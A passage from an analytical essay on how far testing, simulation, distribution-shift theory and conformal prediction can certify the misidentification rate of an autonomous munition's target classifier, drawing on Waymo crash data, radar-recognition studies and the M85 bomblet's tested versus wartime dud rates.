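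How far these arguments apply to the munition depends on whether errors are counted per engagement or per vehicle. With 1,000 civilian vehicles for each tank, one error per million engagements requires a false-alarm rate of one in a billion vehicles, as demanding a number as the aviation figure. Counted per engagement, the goal looks more modest, since Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in 10 million hours.

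### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied the clean-run rule to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show before release, by test driving alone, that their cars' death rate was low enough.

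Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven most of its miles after release, while carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At its pace of more than 4 million miles a week, it must have passed 275 million in early July.

Even so, the company says it has not driven enough to find a statistically significant difference in deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. At least two people have died in crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths about 43% of the time. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. With two deaths, regardless of fault, the fleet would need about 580 million.

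The mileage has been much more informative about less extreme harm. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million of the miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

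So Kalra and Paddock were right about deaths, but a fleet can show a lot about more common failures once it is in service. Waymo could do this because:

- American regulators require it to report crashes, including minor ones.
- Police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities.
- Each car drives all day, and its sensors record what happened.

Armies have almost none of the data on autonomous weapons that Waymo has on its cars. No regulator collects reports of wrong strikes, and there is no good human rate to compare them with. The munition destroys itself and often the evidence with it, and the enemy may hold the ground where it landed. In peacetime the weapon makes hardly any engagements. Waymo also pools the miles of many software versions, which is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the last, but a reviewer would have to decide whether to assume the same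 of a retrained classifier.

A more basic obstacle is that an army gathering evidence by using the munition finds out about misidentifications by striking the wrong targets. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, it would strike about three wrong vehicles in its first 3,000 engagements. By contrast, self-driving cars began by replacing human drivers on ordinary trips, where most failures do only minor damage, such as a scraped bumper.

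### Millions of simulated flights

A simulator can produce 3 million engagements without hurting anyone, but it has its own errors. Suppose it cannot reproduce the glare of low sun on a wet road. If glare affects one in 1,000 real vehicles, and the classifier mistakes one in 1,000 of those for a tank, glare alone causes one error per million vehicles. The munition could classify a billion simulated vehicles without an error and still exceed the limit.

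Engineers can measure how often the simulator is wrong by flying real missions and repeating each one in simulation. But to show that the two disagree less than once in a million engagements, they would need about 3 million real engagements without a disagreement, which is the test the simulator was supposed to replace. With 3,000 such engagements, they can show only that the two disagree less than once in 1,000, and that uncertainty far outweighs whatever precision the millions of simulated runs add. They rarely have a better way to estimate the difference. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) points out that in practice nobody knows the real-world distribution, or even the simulator's exact one.

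Simulation works better where the physics is well understood. Engineers can check a model of wind and navigation error against a few hundred flights and trust it for the rest. Camera images of damaged vehicles are much harder to model.

### Looking where failures are likely

Plain simulation wastes most of its runs on scenes the classifier handles easily. Importance sampling runs the simulator mainly on scenes where failures are likely. To correct for this, it weights each result by the scene's probability in real use divided by its probability in the simulated test.

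Suppose a classifier is used where there is about one civilian vehicle for each tank, so that its error rates per vehicle and per engagement are nearly the same. It makes errors only on buses under a tarpaulin in low sun, which are 1 in 50,000 civilian vehicles, and it mistakes 5% of those for tanks. This gives one error per million civilian vehicles. A simulated test on 10,000 civilian vehicles in their ordinary proportions would have a 99% chance of producing no errors.

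Now the engineers make half of the 10,000 runs show a covered bus in low sun. The 5,000 bus scenes produce about 250 errors. Each error gets a weight of (1/50,000) / (1/2), which is 1 in 25,000, so the estimated rate is

250 × (1/25,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million.

Chance would move this estimate by only about 12% either way. Ordinary simulation would need more than 250 million runs to be as precise.

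Nobody can measure the error rate directly, so the method combines two quantities that are much easier to measure, how common the bad scene is and how often the classifier fails in it. But the estimate is right only if the testers choose the right scene and weight it correctly. If an army covers its requisitioned buses, and they turn out to be 1 in 5,000 vehicles, the true error rate is ten per million, but the simulation still gives one per million.

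Overlooking a cause of failure distorts the estimate more. Suppose the classifier also mistakes every crane lorry of one type for a tank, and that this type makes up 1 in 100,000 civilian vehicles. The true rate is then 11 per million. The 5,000 ordinary scenes have a 95% chance of containing no such lorry, in which case the estimate stays at about one per million. If one does appear, its weight of 2 adds 200 per million, and the estimate jumps to about 18 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare harmful outputs of language models, describes the same instability when one route to failure is sampled too rarely.

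Some newer methods search automatically for scenes that cause failures, and others attach a guarantee to the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives a bound that holds for a limited number of weighted samples. Such a bound accounts for random sampling error but not for a wrong model of what the munition will encounter. That model is usually missing. According to *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting* (2026), testers of real autonomous systems rarely have the explicit probabilities that classical importance sampling requires.

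These methods are already useful for finding faults, which does not require correct probabilities. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two of them on a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. The methods found failures where ordinary random testing found none, and the paper then looked for patterns of sensor noise that the failures had in common. A munition's maker could do the same and repair the faults it found, but it still would not know how many causes of failure remained or how common they were.

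### Replaying what drones have filmed

Drones in Ukraine have filmed a vast number of vehicles in mud, smoke and snow. Engineers can run this footage through a new classifier overnight, and unlike simulator images, it shows real scenes. Labelling it is also feasible, since 3 million pictures at ten seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work.

The person labelling the images may not know what they show, however. If a covered bus looks like a tank to the classifier, it may also look like one to the labeller, and then the comparison shows no error. Even a careful labeller who is wrong once in 1,000 images would put 3,000 wrong labels into a set of 3 million, where a rate of one in a million would produce only about three misidentifications. An expert can recheck each disagreement between the labeller and the classifier, but that leaves the cases where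 both made the same mistake. Settling those takes evidence from the ground, and in war inspectors cannot reach most of the vehicles.

To measure how often a classifier mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, engineers need footage of the vehicles that crews flew past and left alone. The footage that armies label most carefully, which is of confirmed strikes on tanks, is the least suitable because engineers can use it only to test whether the classifier would recognise a tank.

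Testing on peacetime roads solves the labelling problem because practically everything on a motorway is civilian, so every "tank" the classifier reports is an error unless an army convoy was passing. But such a test includes no shelled roads and few buses under tarpaulins, both of which the classifier could encounter in war.

### The argument over realistic simulations

In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected to the Geneva draft's call for tests with "realistic simulations". It warned that such simulations can indicate the behavior only of simpler, deterministic weapons and cannot reliably test more complex systems.

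The warning is sound, but determinism seems the wrong criterion. The munition's classifier is deterministic, because it always produces the same output for the same image, but it is hard to test in simulation because nobody can simulate every scene it will photograph. A weapon that made random choices according to known probabilities would be easier to test this way.

Cummings, who proposed certifying these weapons by testing, accepts much of the objection. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Cummings writes that relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights, since some faults in self-driving cars appeared only on real roads. But Cummings proposes physical test ranges and common testing protocols rather than an outright ban.

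Testing on a range addresses the objection about realism better than the one about numbers. A range that staged 100 engagements every day would need 82 years to reach 3 million. Range tests are useful for revealing unexpected failures and showing where the simulator is wrong, and a few thousand good engagements can help a lot with both.

### The lowest rate that testers can support now

For the whole munition, including its warhead, a generous programme of about 3,000 live engagements without a misidentification would support a rate below 1 in 1,000. Testing the classifier separately allows a larger sample. Suppose camera flights over ordinary roads yield the equivalent of 300,000 independent civilian vehicles, and the classifier calls none of them a tank. This would support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 civilian vehicles. The table converts that rate into a rate per engagement, assuming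 that the munitions engage every tank.

| Civilian vehicles per tank | Misidentification rate that 300,000 clean vehicles support | Clean vehicles needed to support one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every 10 tanks | 1 in a million | 300,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100 | 3 billion |

About 1 in 10,000 engagements is therefore probably the lowest misidentification rate that a well-funded programme could demonstrate today in a place with light civilian traffic, and only for conditions like those in the tests. One in a million could be demonstrated on a battlefield that civilians have almost entirely left, but not over a busy road.

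The easiest way to lower the rate is still to launch where there is less traffic, which follows Littlewood and Strigini's advice to arrange the surroundings. A commander who relies on this has to count the traffic correctly. If surveillance misses half of the civilian vehicles, the true rate is twice what the commander thinks.

More varied recordings would also help, and allies could pool theirs. Ten times as many independent vehicles would support a misidentification rate ten times lower. The archive keeps much of its value when the maker retrains the classifier, because engineers can test the new version on the same recordings in a day or so. But if the maker repeatedly adjusts the classifier until it passes, the classifier becomes tuned to the archive, and a run without errors no longer supports any bound on the rate. A buyer should therefore keep a large part of the recordings secret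 and replace those the maker has seen.

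## What distribution shift does to a proof and to a bound

A bound from testing applies to the test distribution, the mix of situations that the testers sampled. In use the munition meets the deployment distribution, and a small difference between the two can swamp a very low error rate. Take a munition that misidentifies one target per million engagements on its test distribution. In the place where an army uses it, 1 engagement in 1,000 is of a kind that never came up in testing, and the munition gets 10% of those wrong. The overall rate is then

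0.999 × (1 in a million) + 0.001 × (1 in 10) ≈ 101 in a million.

The munition performs as well as before in 99.9% of its engagements, but its overall error rate is about a hundred times higher. The overall rate stays under two per million only if the unseen kind of engagement makes up fewer than about 1 in 100,000.

| Share of engagements of the unseen kind | Misidentifications per million | Engagements in the new place for a 95% chance of meeting the kind once |
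|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | 3 million |

A kind of situation that never appeared in testing can be quite ordinary. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about a UN research institute's report, gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes several warm radiators close together for people. Soldiers who knew of that error from testing could watch for it. If it never came up in testing, they would have no reason to doubt the weapon until after it had fired.

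### Two limits on the damage

Two general inequalities limit how much an error rate can change. The first uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A misidentification is an event, so its probability can change by at most that distance, provided the classifier stays the same and the distributions describe what each vehicle really is as well as how it looks. In the example above the distance is 0.001, so the inequality allows up to 1,001 misidentifications per million, about ten times the true figure.

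Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound by Shai Ben-David and others for a classifier trained in one setting and used in another. The bound has a separate term for changes in the correct answer for the same input. An enemy who deploys inflatable tanks causes such a change, because the pictures look the same but more of the apparent tanks are fake.

The second inequality applies when no situation is more than *W* times as common in use as it was in the tests. The error rate in use is then at most *W* times the error rate in the tests, because each situation contributes its frequency multiplied by its own error rate. The error rate can reach this limit. The false-alarm rate of the classifier that errs only on tracked excavators rose tenfold when excavators went from 1 in 100 civilian vehicles to 1 in 10. If a situation that arises in use never occurred in the tests, *W* is infinite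 and the inequality gives no limit.

Bounds that add the distance between the old and new distributions to the old error rate are useful for ordinary error rates. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time is wrong at most 5.1% of the time after a shift of 0.001. For an error rate of one in a million, the distance has to be around one in a million for the bound to be useful. To show that, testers must rule out an unseen kind of engagement that makes up 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million engagements in the new place. With that many engagements, they could measure the error rate directly.

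*W* is no easier to certify. Suppose a dangerous scene makes up 1 engagement in 100,000 in the tests and 1 in 10,000 in use. Testers who sample 3,000 engagements from each would expect to see it 0.03 times in the first sample and 0.3 times in the second. Most likely they would see it in neither, so they would have no sign that *W* is at least 10. They also have no complete list of scenes to count.

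### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to attach a guarantee to a classifier whose workings nobody understands. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. It produces a set of possible labels for each picture, and the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 99%. The munition could use it like this:

1. Engineers take 999 labelled pictures that played no part in training. They give each a score for how badly the right label fits the classifier's output, for instance one minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label.
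2. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as a threshold.
3. For a new vehicle, the software scores every possible label and keeps those at or below the threshold.
4. The munition dives only if "tank" is the only label left.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set therefore includes the right label at least 990 times in 1,000. This holds for a poor classifier too, but its sets are larger and the weapon dives less often.

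The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 pictures is equally likely. This assumption is weaker than independence, but pictures from a new place usually violate it.

Even without a shift, the guarantee is weaker than it looks because it is an average over all vehicles. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that has memorised the 90% of cases it saw in training and fails on all the others. It reaches 90% coverage but is useless on the unseen cases, where it is needed.

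The 1% is also a rate per vehicle. With 1,000 civilian vehicles for each tank, it allows up to ten wrong dives for every right one. Lowering the rate to one vehicle in a million takes at least 999,999 labelled pictures. With fewer, the rule keeps every label for every vehicle, so the munition never dives.

If engineers know the shift, they can correct for it. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each old example by how many times as common such examples are under the new conditions. They tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, over 5,000 random splits of the data. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. The weighted version covered 90.8% of the shifted cases, using the exact weights that had produced the shift.

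Weighting reduces the effective sample size. In the excavator example, each excavator gets a weight of 10 and every other vehicle about 0.9. By a common rule of thumb that Tibshirani and colleagues cite, the 300,000 weighted vehicles then provide only about as much information as 165,000 unweighted ones.

*Covariate shift* means that the mix of pictures changes but a given picture still has the same chance of showing a tank. A change in the ratio of tanks to civilian vehicles is *label shift*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers weights for both. Label shift is easier to measure for a commander, who can count traffic from the air. Measuring covariate shift would require knowing how many times as common each possible picture has become, which nobody can count.

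*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) removes the need to know the shift. The loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of total variation distances, each measuring the effect of swapping the new case with an old one. Engineers can give more weight to recent data, which is probably closer to the present. On records of Australian electricity use, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for long stretches, while the reweighted method's stayed near it. Only the scores need to be similar, so a new road colour does no harm if it doesn't affect the classifier's scores. Engineers still have to assume that the distances are small. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains a simpler theorem of this type, in which a shift of size ρ reduces coverage by at most ρ. For a failure rate of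 one in a million, ρ again has to be tiny.

### When nobody knows the shift

An army usually has labelled pictures from its tests and plenty of unlabelled pictures from the new place. It would be convenient if these were enough. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that in general they are not. They considered three assumptions:

- The unlabelled pictures from the two places are similar.
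- Some classifier of the chosen type does well in both places.
- The shift is a covariate shift, so a given picture has the same chance of showing a tank in both.

If either of the first two assumptions fails, the others do not guarantee success for any method that has no labelled examples from the new place. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that the resulting classifier can, with probability above one half, have an error rate above one half.

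Ben-David and colleagues also constructed pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, where reweighting helps a great deal in one and does serious damage in the other. Collecting more data doesn't always solve the problem either. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions the number of samples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible pictures is enormous. It also shows that in some settings most of the samples can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper.

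*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves a matching result for prediction sets. When the shift is unknown, sets with a guaranteed error rate in the new place are uninformative. If the permitted error is 5% and the confidence is 95%, the set must contain almost any given answer at least 90% of the time. The munition would then nearly always keep both "tank" and "civilian vehicle" in its set, and so would almost never dive. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) contains a similar proof, but adds that knowing either the shift or how labels depend on inputs would be enough to avoid this. Both papers instead use guarantees that become accurate only as the samples grow and are not assured at any particular sample size.

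These theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every possible shift. A real shift may be mild, and a classifier may handle it well, but a reviewer can't certify that from unlabelled footage alone.

### Radar pictures from a new place

Measurements suggest that real shifts are often not mild. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) is a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken by a drone over city streets, a factory, woodland, bare soil and sandstone, at four downward angles. The team trained ten recognition methods on some of the images and tested them on others, changing one condition at a time.

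| What differed between training and test | Best accuracy of any method |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar signal | 84.6% |
| Angle at which the radar looked down | 43.1% |
| Scene (from open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 29.0% |

In the scene test, the training and test places did not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 and neither inequality limits how much performance can drop.

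The table overstates the problem for the munition in some respects. Confusing two models of lorry counts as an error here but would not matter to a weapon looking for tanks. The tests with changed conditions also used less than half as much training data as the random split. The first row probably overstates performance, because a random split puts near-identical pictures of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets.

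In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a network scored 96.8% on new pictures from its training scenes and 22.8% on new scenes, where guessing would score 2.5%. With the vehicle blanked out, a network still scored 75.6% on the training scenes, so the background alone carried information about the vehicle's type. On new scenes, blanking out the background raised accuracy to 30.8%.

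The same thing happens with military vehicles. On MSTAR, a set of radar images from the 1990s that includes tanks and armoured personnel carriers, Shaya's network scored 99.1%. When the middle of each image was blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground, it still scored 73.3%, against 10% for guessing. Researchers have known about this weakness for about twenty years. A maker could report the 99.1% honestly and still be selling a system that relies partly on the background to identify vehicles.

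Shaya also varied the angle while holding the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Real collections of pictures are usually patchy, with some vehicles photographed from every angle and others not, so Shaya also trained networks on such a collection. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing vehicles fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and the network misidentified 89.5% of their pictures as a vehicle it had seen from the test angle.

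That last result worries me more than the falls in accuracy, because armies film enemy tanks from attack angles more carefully than they film buses. If a munition's training pictures from a steep angle are mostly of tanks, it may tend to label anything viewed from that angle as a tank.

### Where a proof stops

A proof does not depend on how often different situations occur. If engineers have proved that the munition never dives outside its box for any reported position and any vehicle speed up to 40 metres per second, the result holds on an empty road or in a traffic jam, in any season, and for any mix of vehicles. They do not need to estimate a distance or a factor *W* to apply it under new conditions.

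A proof implies nothing about cases outside its stated set. A motorcycle at 50 metres per second might leave the box during the dive, and the proof doesn't establish whether the software would handle it. If a proof rules out every failure inside its set, the failure rate in use is at most the share of cases that fall outside the set. That share can change with where the army uses the munition. If 1 vehicle in 10,000 exceeds the proof's speed limit, the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but that bound may not hold over a racetrack, where more vehicles exceed the limit.

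However, it is often easy to check whether an engagement falls inside the set a proof covers. The software can measure a vehicle's speed and refuse to dive if it is above 40 metres per second, and engineers can prove that the refusal works. The munition then gives up some targets, but its guarantee still holds. A statistical bound has no such boundary to check, and the munition's failure rate can climb a hundredfold without the software detecting anything unusual in any single engagement.

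This advantage depends on trustworthy measurements. If a jammer feeds the munition a false position, the proof about *reported* positions still holds but is useless. For the classifier, the advantage mostly disappears, because practically every picture taken in use falls outside the tiny sets of images that tools can prove anything about.

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) connects the two kinds of evidence. It measures a shift by how far, on average, the old inputs would have to move to turn into the new ones. The expected error then grows by at most that distance multiplied by the network's sensitivity, which is the most its error can change per unit of change in the input. Verification tools can prove a limit on the sensitivity. The result assumes covariate shift and an error measure that changes smoothly, and its accuracy depends on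 the estimate of the distance. Suppose a change of one brightness step can alter the error measure by at most 0.1. An average shift of a hundredth of a step could then add 1 in 1,000 to the expected error, which is a thousand times the one-in-a-million target. For pictures of a new country, the average shift is surely far larger.

### An enemy who picks the scenes

An enemy can change how common each situation is, and so change the average error rate. The classifier that mistook 5% of covered buses in low sun for tanks made only one error per million vehicles, because such buses were rare. An enemy who discovers this can send covered buses down the road at sunset to make the weapon waste munitions. The figures in the test report are still correct, but the error rate for that traffic is 5%, which is 50,000 times the advertised rate.

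Small alterations to an input can be enough to cause a failure. In an experiment described in Popular Science, researchers used tape to make the 3 on a 35 mph sign look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph.

Testers can partly protect against distribution shift by bounding the failure rate for the worst kind of scene instead of the average. They could divide scenes into 20 kinds and show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each. The average over any mix of these kinds, including one an enemy chooses, is then also below 1 in 1,000. To have 95% confidence in all 20 results at once, testers need 5,989 trials of each kind without a failure, or about 120,000 in total, which is expensive but feasible for camera flights.

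It still leaves the enemy free to look for the worst scenes within a kind, such as one particular bus with one particular tarpaulin. Dividing the kinds more finely eventually leads to single pictures, where only a proof can help. Having a team of attackers try to fool the classifier is worth doing, but Gokavarapu and colleagues warn against treating the team's failure as evidence of robustness. The enemy may search in ways the team did not.

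### Certifying again after the shift

If old data cannot support a guarantee in new conditions, engineers can collect new data in those conditions. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, did this for a simulated car that overtakes another while a third approaches in the opposite lane. The car's basic controller collided or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. They added a learned safety filter, which takes over when it predicts danger, and used conformal prediction on 10,000 recorded states to set how early it does so. Five filters that differed only in their random starting settings failed in 2% to 22% of trials.

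More cautious settings should have produced fewer failures, but the failure rate did not fall steadily. Tabbara and colleagues think this is partly because 50 trials are few and partly because the filter itself causes a distribution shift. A cautious filter takes over while the other cars are still far away, and its training included very few such situations.

Their remedy is to test the finished system again, from starting positions drawn from the deployment distribution, and to calculate a bound on the failure rate from the number of failures. A combination of all five filters failed twice in 50 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 12% at 95% confidence. Drawing from the deployment distribution is easy in a simulator, but an army can't do it before it knows where it will fight.

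The self-inflicted shift could affect the munition, though. Suppose its makers add a rule that it must fly closer before diving whenever the classifier is unsure. Although meant as a safeguard, the rule changes the angle of the pictures, and the radar results show how much that can matter. The makers would need to test the whole munition again.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) shows how a threshold set on old data can fail. Power grid operators must know whether losing any single line would overload the others. A full calculation for every line is slow, so they use a quick approximate score and skip the full calculation for lines that look safe. Manoharan set the skipping threshold on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped cases would be dangerous, then put the grids under stress. The threshold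 still worked on one of three test grids, but on the other two the dangerous share of skipped cases reached 50% to 86%.

Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not solve the problem. On the largest grid, under stress, 97% of the dangerous cases had a score that predicted no overload, and no threshold on that score can separate them from the safe ones. Similarly, if a munition's classifier gives a bus a perfect tank score, raising the threshold would not separate the bus from real tanks.

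Manoharan's solution is an audit. In every time window, the system runs the full calculation on a small random sample of cases and uses only those results to decide which cases can skip it. If the audit shows that the quick score has become useless, the system runs the full calculation on every case. On the largest grid, after a new controller had changed how the grid ran, the old threshold let through 67% dangerous cases, while the audited version let through 1% and ran about half of the full calculations. In a separate test, the audited system exceeded its 15% limit in at most 5.8% of windows, against a permitted 10%.

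The guarantee holds under any shift because it never relies on old data. It works so well because the true answer is quick to calculate, in about 12 milliseconds on one of the grids. For the munition, someone has to find out what was under the tarpaulin. The two cases also need very different sample sizes. At 90% confidence, a limit of 15% takes 15 clean audits per window and a limit of 5% takes 45, while a limit of one in a million would take about 2.3 million.

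Zhou and colleagues instead use the fresh sample to train a second, smaller model that predicts where the old classifier is likely to be wrong. Conformal prediction then keeps the overall guarantee valid for the new conditions. Predicting these errors is easier than classifying, so the second model can be trained on fewer examples than the classifier. A munition could hold fire wherever this model predicted a mistake. The method would need labelled examples of vehicles from the area, probably at least several hundred.

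### What an army can do in the field

The simplest protection is to use the munition only in conditions that the tests covered, and to have its software enforce the limits it can measure, such as the hour, the height and the viewing angle. Shaya proposes that the system pass the decision to an analyst when the viewing angle is too far from that of every stored picture of a candidate vehicle. This rule doesn't require a better classifier because it uses only the angle, which the system already has. Shaya adds that a gap in the stored pictures produces wrong answers with high confidence, so a munition that holds fire only when the classifier's confidence is low would miss the gap. Limits on hour and angle don't protect against differences that the software can't measure, such as a new local habit of covering vehicles.

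Before using the munition in a new area, an army could fly it there unarmed and record what it would have struck. A few dozen engagements would be enough to reveal a collapse like the one in the radar results, where most answers are wrong. The test is much less likely to reveal the hundredfold rise in errors in the example at the start of this section. At 101 errors per million, 3,000 unarmed engagements have only a 26% chance of producing even one error.

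The same 3,000 engagements have a 95% chance of including at least one of the unseen kind. Testers who look through the recordings for unfamiliar vehicles and scenes will therefore learn more than testers who only count errors, provided they know what the original tests contained. A maker should hand over that list with the munition. (Automatic monitors that compare new pictures with old ones do a similar job faster, though an unfamiliar picture is not necessarily one that the classifier gets wrong.)

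Once the munition is in use, a stopping rule limits the harm from whatever the tests missed. If the army grounds the munition after the first confirmed misidentification, and investigators detect one in ten misidentifications, then on average at most about ten wrong strikes happen, up to and including the first that they detect. This holds for any error rate and any distribution shift, because the error rate only affects how soon those strikes happen. The bound assumes that investigators are equally likely to detect each mistake.

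Delay greatly weakens the rule. If an army launches 500 munitions a day, each strikes something, and 9% of the strikes are wrong, about 135 more wrong strikes will happen in the three days investigators need for a confirmation. The army could limit this by launching only a few munitions in a new area until the first results are in.

### An experiment on how much bounds slip

An experiment could measure how far a tested error rate usually rises in a new place, which theory can't determine. Engineers would measure a classifier's false-alarm rate on civilian vehicles in one region, then measure it again in many others without retraining. Most of this could be done on ordinary roads, where almost every vehicle is civilian and labeling takes little work. If the original rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenfold rise would produce about ten errors in a sample of 10,000 vehicles per region.

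If the organisers tested 59 regions chosen at random and the rate rose no more than tenfold in any of them, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such moves raise the rate more than tenfold. That would take about 590,000 vehicles, which is a lot but within reach of an alliance. A reviewer could then ask makers to demonstrate a rate one-tenth of what the law or the buyer tolerates. If hundredfold rises turned out to be common, a bound from one region would be of very little use in another, and the reviewer should insist on local tests every time.

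To represent war as well, the experiment would need some regions with wrecks, smoke and covered vehicles, staged on military ranges, and a separate team with a copy of the classifier and a few months to defeat it. The team's result should stay out of the average, because an enemy won't choose scenes at random.

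## How tested failure rates have held up in war

Armies test weapons at home and then fire them elsewhere, so wartime use provides a crude, unplanned check on tested failure rates. The best-documented case is the M85, an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and scatters them from a few hundred metres up. Each has a fuze designed to explode it on impact and a self-destruct device designed to explode it a few seconds later if the fuze fails. Its maker, Israel Military Industries (IMI), claimed that fewer than 1% would remain as duds.

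King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, collected the test results and then surveyed places in south Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006.

| Dud rate | Basis |
|---|---|
| 0.06% | IMI's tests, counting only duds whose fuzes had armed |
| 0.74% | British acceptance tests, and the rate British commanders assumed in Iraq in 2003 |
| 1.11% | Norwegian trial in 2006, with 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets |
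| 2.04% | Earlier Norwegian test |
| 2.3% | British stock, tested in Norway in 2005 |
| 4% to 8% | A bomb-disposal expert's recollection of southern Iraq in 2003 |
| 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% | Three surveyed sites in south Lebanon |

The 2006 trial was the most thorough of the tests. Norwegian gunners fired 192 shells at a flat gravel field, where sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. The results give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.3% at 95% confidence. The failure rate in Lebanon was about eight times that bound.

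### Counting duds in south Lebanon

Israel did not release the number of shells it had fired, so the researchers worked it out from the debris. Each shell leaves an empty casing, a base section and a metal plate that pushed the bomblets out. They multiplied the number of shells by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell, to get the total number of bomblets. A trained clearance team searched the surface, swept the ground with detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres, and recorded the position of every dud it found.

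At the first site, at most four shells left at least 19 duds. Three shells left 17 duds at the second site, and one shell left six at the third. In total, 42 of the 392 bomblets were duds, or 10.7%. The Norwegian rate would predict about four duds. If the bomblets failed independently, the 95% range would be about 8% to 14%, but they came from only eight shells, so the uncertainty is larger.

The researchers left out shells that had opened too low or not at all. Three of these fell at the third site, and counting them would raise that site's failure rate from 12% to 25%.

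The survey has a bias in the other direction, because the researchers knew only of places where someone had found duds. If the true rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the rest would show an average rate of about 2.6%. This bias could make 1% look like 2% or 3%, but not 10%. It could still hide variation between strikes. Another clearance group estimated 1.5% to 3% at a different site, though it expected a full search to find more.

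The publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, clears mines and campaigned against cluster munitions, and Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work. But one of the three researchers was the chief scientist of Norway's defence research institute, and the team published the counts for each site.

### Why the tests were wrong

Soft ground and frightened crews cause duds, but neither explains the failures in Lebanon well, because the ground was mostly hard and the Israeli gunners were professionals who were not under fire. The bomblets were about 16 years old, compared with eight or nine for those in the Norwegian trial, and the explosive delay in the self-destruct device deteriorates with age. The Israeli guns may also have used stronger charges, which make the shell spin faster, damaging more bomblets as they leave it. In the trial, the dud rate was 0.92% with the weaker charge and 1.47% with the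 stronger one. King and colleagues do not say how much each cause contributed.

Only 9 of the 104 duds in the trial had armed, compared with about half of those in Lebanon. In an armed dud, both the fuze and the self-destruct device have failed. Unarmed duds were about five times as common in Lebanon as in the trial, and armed duds were more than 50 times as common.

The trial had hardly tested the self-destruct device, because nearly every armed bomblet exploded when it hit the gravel. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed the device, and it worked in 26 of them. Based on those results, its failure rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. The device also shares a detonator with the main fuze and cannot work unless the bomblet has armed, so a single fault can disable both.

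### How the makers and users replied

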